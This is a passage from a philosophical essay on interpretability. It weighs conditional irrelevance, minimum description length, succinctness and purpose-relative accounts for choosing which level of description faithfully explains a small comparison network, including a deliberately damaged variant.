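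But the same reasoning seems to lead back to the level of neurons, because an experimenter can also change h₁ without changing h₂. Franklin-Hall makes a similar complaint about Woodward's approach, which ranks explanations by how many "what if" questions they answer. She argues that high-level explanations are "uniformly impoverished" by this standard. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) adopts the same standard but acknowledges that other aspects of explanatory power may lead to different results.

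### When details stop mattering

Woodward argues that an explanation loses nothing by omitting conditionally irrelevant details. Suppose some coarse variables and some finer details each affect an outcome. The details are conditionally irrelevant if, once we fix the values of the coarse variables, no change in the details that is consistent with those values affects the outcome. This condition is stronger than multiple realizability, which only requires that some different details give the same coarse value.

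The small network meets this condition on its sixteen inputs. Both h₁ and h₂ affect the answer, but once we know that the first pair differs, it doesn't matter which of the two neurons is active. The condition can fail if we force the neurons into states that no input produces, such as 1 and 1, so we also need to specify the interventions when we claim that a detail is irrelevant.

Whether coarse variables of this kind exist depends on the system. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who point out that if small details always mattered, modelling a bulldozer would mean modelling its quarks. They call this possibility "model chaos". Small details may always matter in some trained networks, and those networks would have no good explanation above the level of neurons or weights, however convenient a higher-level one might be.

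*Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, also allows for cases in between, where higher-level facts make some lower-level details irrelevant but not others. The small network is an example when its inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1. Once we know the sizes of the two differences, p and q, the individual neurons in the first hidden layer don't matter. If we know only that both pairs differ, the sizes still matter, but they change the answer on just 0.7% or so of random inputs. Woodward accepts explanations that omit details with this "almost irrelevance", especially when nobody could construct the full explanation.

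Woodward concludes only that the higher-level explanation is no worse for the outcome in question, not that it is better. A colour variable that covers every shade, plus a rule for which shades make Sophie peck, would do as well as "red or not red". Another reason he gives for preferring higher levels is that an explanation has to show how the outcome depends on its causes, and nobody can do this for the stock market starting from particle physics.

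That reason is weaker for neural networks, because anyone who has the weights can run the network. But a single run gives the answer for only one input. Sixteen runs would show how the small network's answer depends on its inputs, while no feasible number of runs would show this for a language model. Conditional irrelevance is therefore a good argument against the view that only the weights can explain a network faithfully, but it doesn't show that the higher levels are privileged.

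### Looking for the shortest description

Another option is to privilege whichever level gives the shortest accurate description. Gauderis and colleagues develop this idea from the principle of minimum description length, on which the best hypothesis is the one that takes the fewest bits to state, including the bits needed to correct its errors. They treat the length of an explanation as its complexity, and the number of bits needed to correct it as a measure of how unfaithful it is. Since researchers know exactly what a network computes, Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within that limit, rather than trading complexity against faithfulness.

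The description length has two terms, representation complexity and interpretation complexity. Representation complexity is the length needed to write down the parts of the network and how they are connected. Interpretation complexity is the length needed to say what the parts mean to a person.

Their worked example uses 8 bits for each number and 16 bits for each box or wire in a diagram. We can apply the same bit counts to the small network's first weight matrix, W₁.

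| Description of W₁ | Boxes and wires | Numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix for all four inputs | 3 × 16 = 48 | 16 × 8 = 128 | 176 bits |
| A separate matrix for each pair | 6 × 16 = 96 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 160 bits |
| One matrix, used for both pairs | 6 × 16 = 96 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 128 bits |

Splitting the matrix by pairs adds wiring but removes the zeros. The matrices for the two pairs are also identical, so we need to write the numbers only once. The shortest description in the table treats the two comparisons as the same operation, as the three-comparison algorithm does.

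The second term can cancel this gain. Splitting the matrix into two parts saves 16 bits, so it improves the explanation only if describing what the parts mean takes at most 16 bits more than before. That description can be very short for someone who already thinks in terms of "same" and "different", but someone without those concepts would need longer definitions. Gauderis and colleagues accept that this term is subjective. They suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to parts that people are likely to understand, so that compressing the network also makes it easier to interpret. The code then depends on someone's judgement of what people understand.

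Which description is shortest also depends on how many bits are assigned to each box or wire. If each adds more than about 21 bits, the undivided matrix has a shorter description than two separate ones, and above 32 bits it has the shortest of the three. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact values assigned in their example matter less than the fact that each improvement reduces the total. That is fair for their example, a classifier with 64 inputs whose description shrinks from 2,096 bits to 1,824 and then 1,744, but in the small network these values determine which description is shortest.

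Another choice is how much error to allow. Gauderis and colleagues require that someone could reconstruct each part of the network from its explanation, with an error within a tolerance ε. They describe faithfulness as relative rather than absolute because the user chooses both ε and how to measure the error.

How accurate a reconstruction of the small network is depends on whether we measure error in its weights or in its answers. Changing w from 0.99 to 1.01 is an error of only 0.02 in the weight, but the network then answers "yes" to every input, which is wrong for half of them. Changing w from 0.99 to 0.01 is an error of 0.98, but all sixteen answers stay right. Gauderis and colleagues say that reconstructing the parts necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if the reconstruction is exact, but otherwise a small error in a part can cause a large error in the answers.

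Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities in it, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They note that these measures may rank explanations differently. The description that counts mismatched pairs has one intermediate variable and the one that makes three comparisons has two, so the count is simpler by number of entities. But if we write each rule as a table, the three comparisons all use the same four-row table, while the count needs sixteen rows to get from the inputs to the number of mismatches and three more to get from there to the answer. The three comparisons are therefore simpler by description length.

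### Whether a list of weights is an algorithm

Seiller uses economy more narrowly, to say when a program has an informative algorithm. Seiller defines an algorithm as a finite diagram of states connected by named operations. A neural network's full list of matrices fits this definition, so one could call the network its own algorithm. Seiller objects that such a list isn't informative, because an algorithm should be a succinct description that people can understand and communicate.

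The formal version fixes a function f that grows more slowly than its input, such as a square root. A program P has a succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

size(A) ≤ f(size(P)).

Seiller then shows that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm approaches zero as programs get larger, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long programs. We should therefore not expect a network with randomly chosen weights to have a succinct algorithm.

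Trained networks aren't random choices, though, because training selects weights that solve a task. Networks that solve modular addition, for example, have short descriptions. The result is a good reason not to assume that every network has a readable algorithm, but it doesn't show how often trained ones do. The definition also can't determine whether a single network has one, because it constrains how fast f grows without fixing its value at any particular size. With 36 weights, one choice of f would admit the three comparisons and another would exclude them.

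Succinctness also differs from faithfulness. The false algorithm that compares x₁ with x₃ is exactly as short as the true one. A network's weights still describe it correctly even if it has no succinct algorithm. Succinctness can help to choose among faithful explanations, but only after someone has chosen a code and a measure of error.

### Choosing a level by purpose

If we have to choose a level of description, perhaps the choice should depend on what people want to know. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the context determines which alternatives the question contrasts and what counts as relevant. "Why did the network answer 'no'?" might mean "Why did it answer 'no' rather than 'yes'?" or "Why did it answer 'no' on this input rather than that one?"

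Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that a phenomenon involves many causal patterns, and that researchers' interests determine which of them explains it. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite her to support their view that a good explanation suits the goals, limitations and background knowledge of the people who use it.

The obvious objection is that making faithfulness depend on purpose turns it into a matter of taste. If an explanation does badly for one purpose, its supporters could name another. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a related objection to van Fraassen in 1987, arguing that if context can make any relation count as relevance, almost any fact can explain any other. Allowing any alignment map creates much the same problem.

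The reply is that people choose a question to suit their purpose, but the answer depends on the network. Their interests may affect which of the following questions they ask about the small network, though none of the answers is a matter of opinion.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why "no" rather than "yes" on 1, 0, 1, 1? | Exactly one pair differs, and w is less than 1. |
| Why an output of 0.01 rather than 1? | g₃ carries the mismatch forward, and the output neuron subtracts 0.99 of it. |
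| Why does switching off h₁ change the answer? | Only h₁ detects that x₁ is larger than x₂. |
| Why "no" on 1, 0, 0.004, 0? | The smaller difference is less than 1/199 of the larger. |

Woodward takes a similar position. Our interests determine which outcome we want to explain, and our abilities limit which explanations we can produce. But whether a detail is irrelevant to that outcome depends on the world. This also answers Kitcher and Salmon, because an intervention can now test whether a detail is relevant.

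Some room for taste remains, because people have to decide how much error to tolerate and may disagree about whether 0.7% is negligible. They could also choose a question after seeing which one their explanation answers well. Stating the question and the tolerance before running the test prevents this and lets anyone check the result, whatever their interests.

Carl Craver and David Kaplan reached a similar view about detail in *Are More Details Better?* (2020). Critics had accused philosophers who study mechanisms of believing every added detail improves an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies this and accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy. Craver and Kaplan argue that more relevant details are better, and that a detail is relevant only to a particular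 contrast, such as why one thing happened rather than another.

This test also applies to details from lower levels, which don't automatically make a description better. The rounding error from storing 0.99 in binary explains the last digit of the small network's output, but it is irrelevant to the answer "no".

### An algorithm that the network almost follows

The hardest case for this approach is a network that usually, but not always, follows a simple algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that makes the three comparisons, except that it treats one mismatched pair as matching and gives the wrong answer. A modified algorithm with the same mistake would describe the network exactly. Strictly by their definition, the network implements the modified algorithm and not the original.

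They still see reasons to prefer the original algorithm. It seems natural to say the network misrepresents the pair as matching, and that this helps explain the wrong answer. But the modified algorithm contains the same mistake, so measured against it, the network has made no error. The original may also be simpler, and routinely choosing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. Finally, if the network belongs to a larger system that corrects its errors, the original may describe what the corrections move it towards.

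We can test these reasons by damaging the small network. In W₁, the weight from x₂ to h₂ is 1. If we set it to 0, h₂ is always 0, and the network no longer detects when x₂ is larger than x₁. It treats the pair 0, 1 as matching and gets four of its sixteen answers wrong. For instance, it answers "yes" instead of "no" on 0, 1, 1, 1.

If we replace the first comparison, "is x₁ equal to x₂?", with "is x₁ no larger than x₂?", the modified algorithm matches the damaged network on every input and every swap.

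| Algorithm | Answers that match the damaged network | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Original: x₁ equals x₂ | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Modified: x₁ is no larger than x₂ | 16 of 16 | 100% |

Neither simplicity nor prediction favours the original rule here. The two rules are about equally short. If the objects came in three kinds, 0, 1 and 2, the damaged network would also treat the pair 1, 2 as matching, and only the modified rule predicts this.

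Further training wouldn't necessarily restore the original comparison either. The sum that enters h₂ is now never above zero on the sixteen inputs, and the usual training method doesn't adjust the weights into a ReLU neuron that is never active. Training might still correct the answers by changing other weights.

The argument from misrepresentation is more persuasive, but it doesn't require an inaccurate account of the mechanism. On the input 0, 0, 1, 1, we can force h₁ to 1, so that the network behaves as though x₁ were larger than x₂. The modified algorithm's variable can therefore be wrong too. But the modified rule doesn't show that "yes" is the wrong answer to 0, 1, 1, 1. We know that from the task, which is to determine whether the two pairs have the same relation.

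In other cases, the simpler account is better. Suppose an image classifier follows a short rule except on three images out of a million, and the exceptions have nothing in common. An exact algorithm would have to list them. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions separately is usually more useful, and the principle of minimum description length allows it. No information is lost as long as the list stays with the rule, and someone who wants to know why the classifier fails on one of those images will need the list more than the rule.

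The damaged network's mistakes have a common cause. With the first pair, the network tests whether x₁ is no larger than x₂, when it should test whether they are equal. Calling the mistakes exceptions to the original algorithm would hide this cause.
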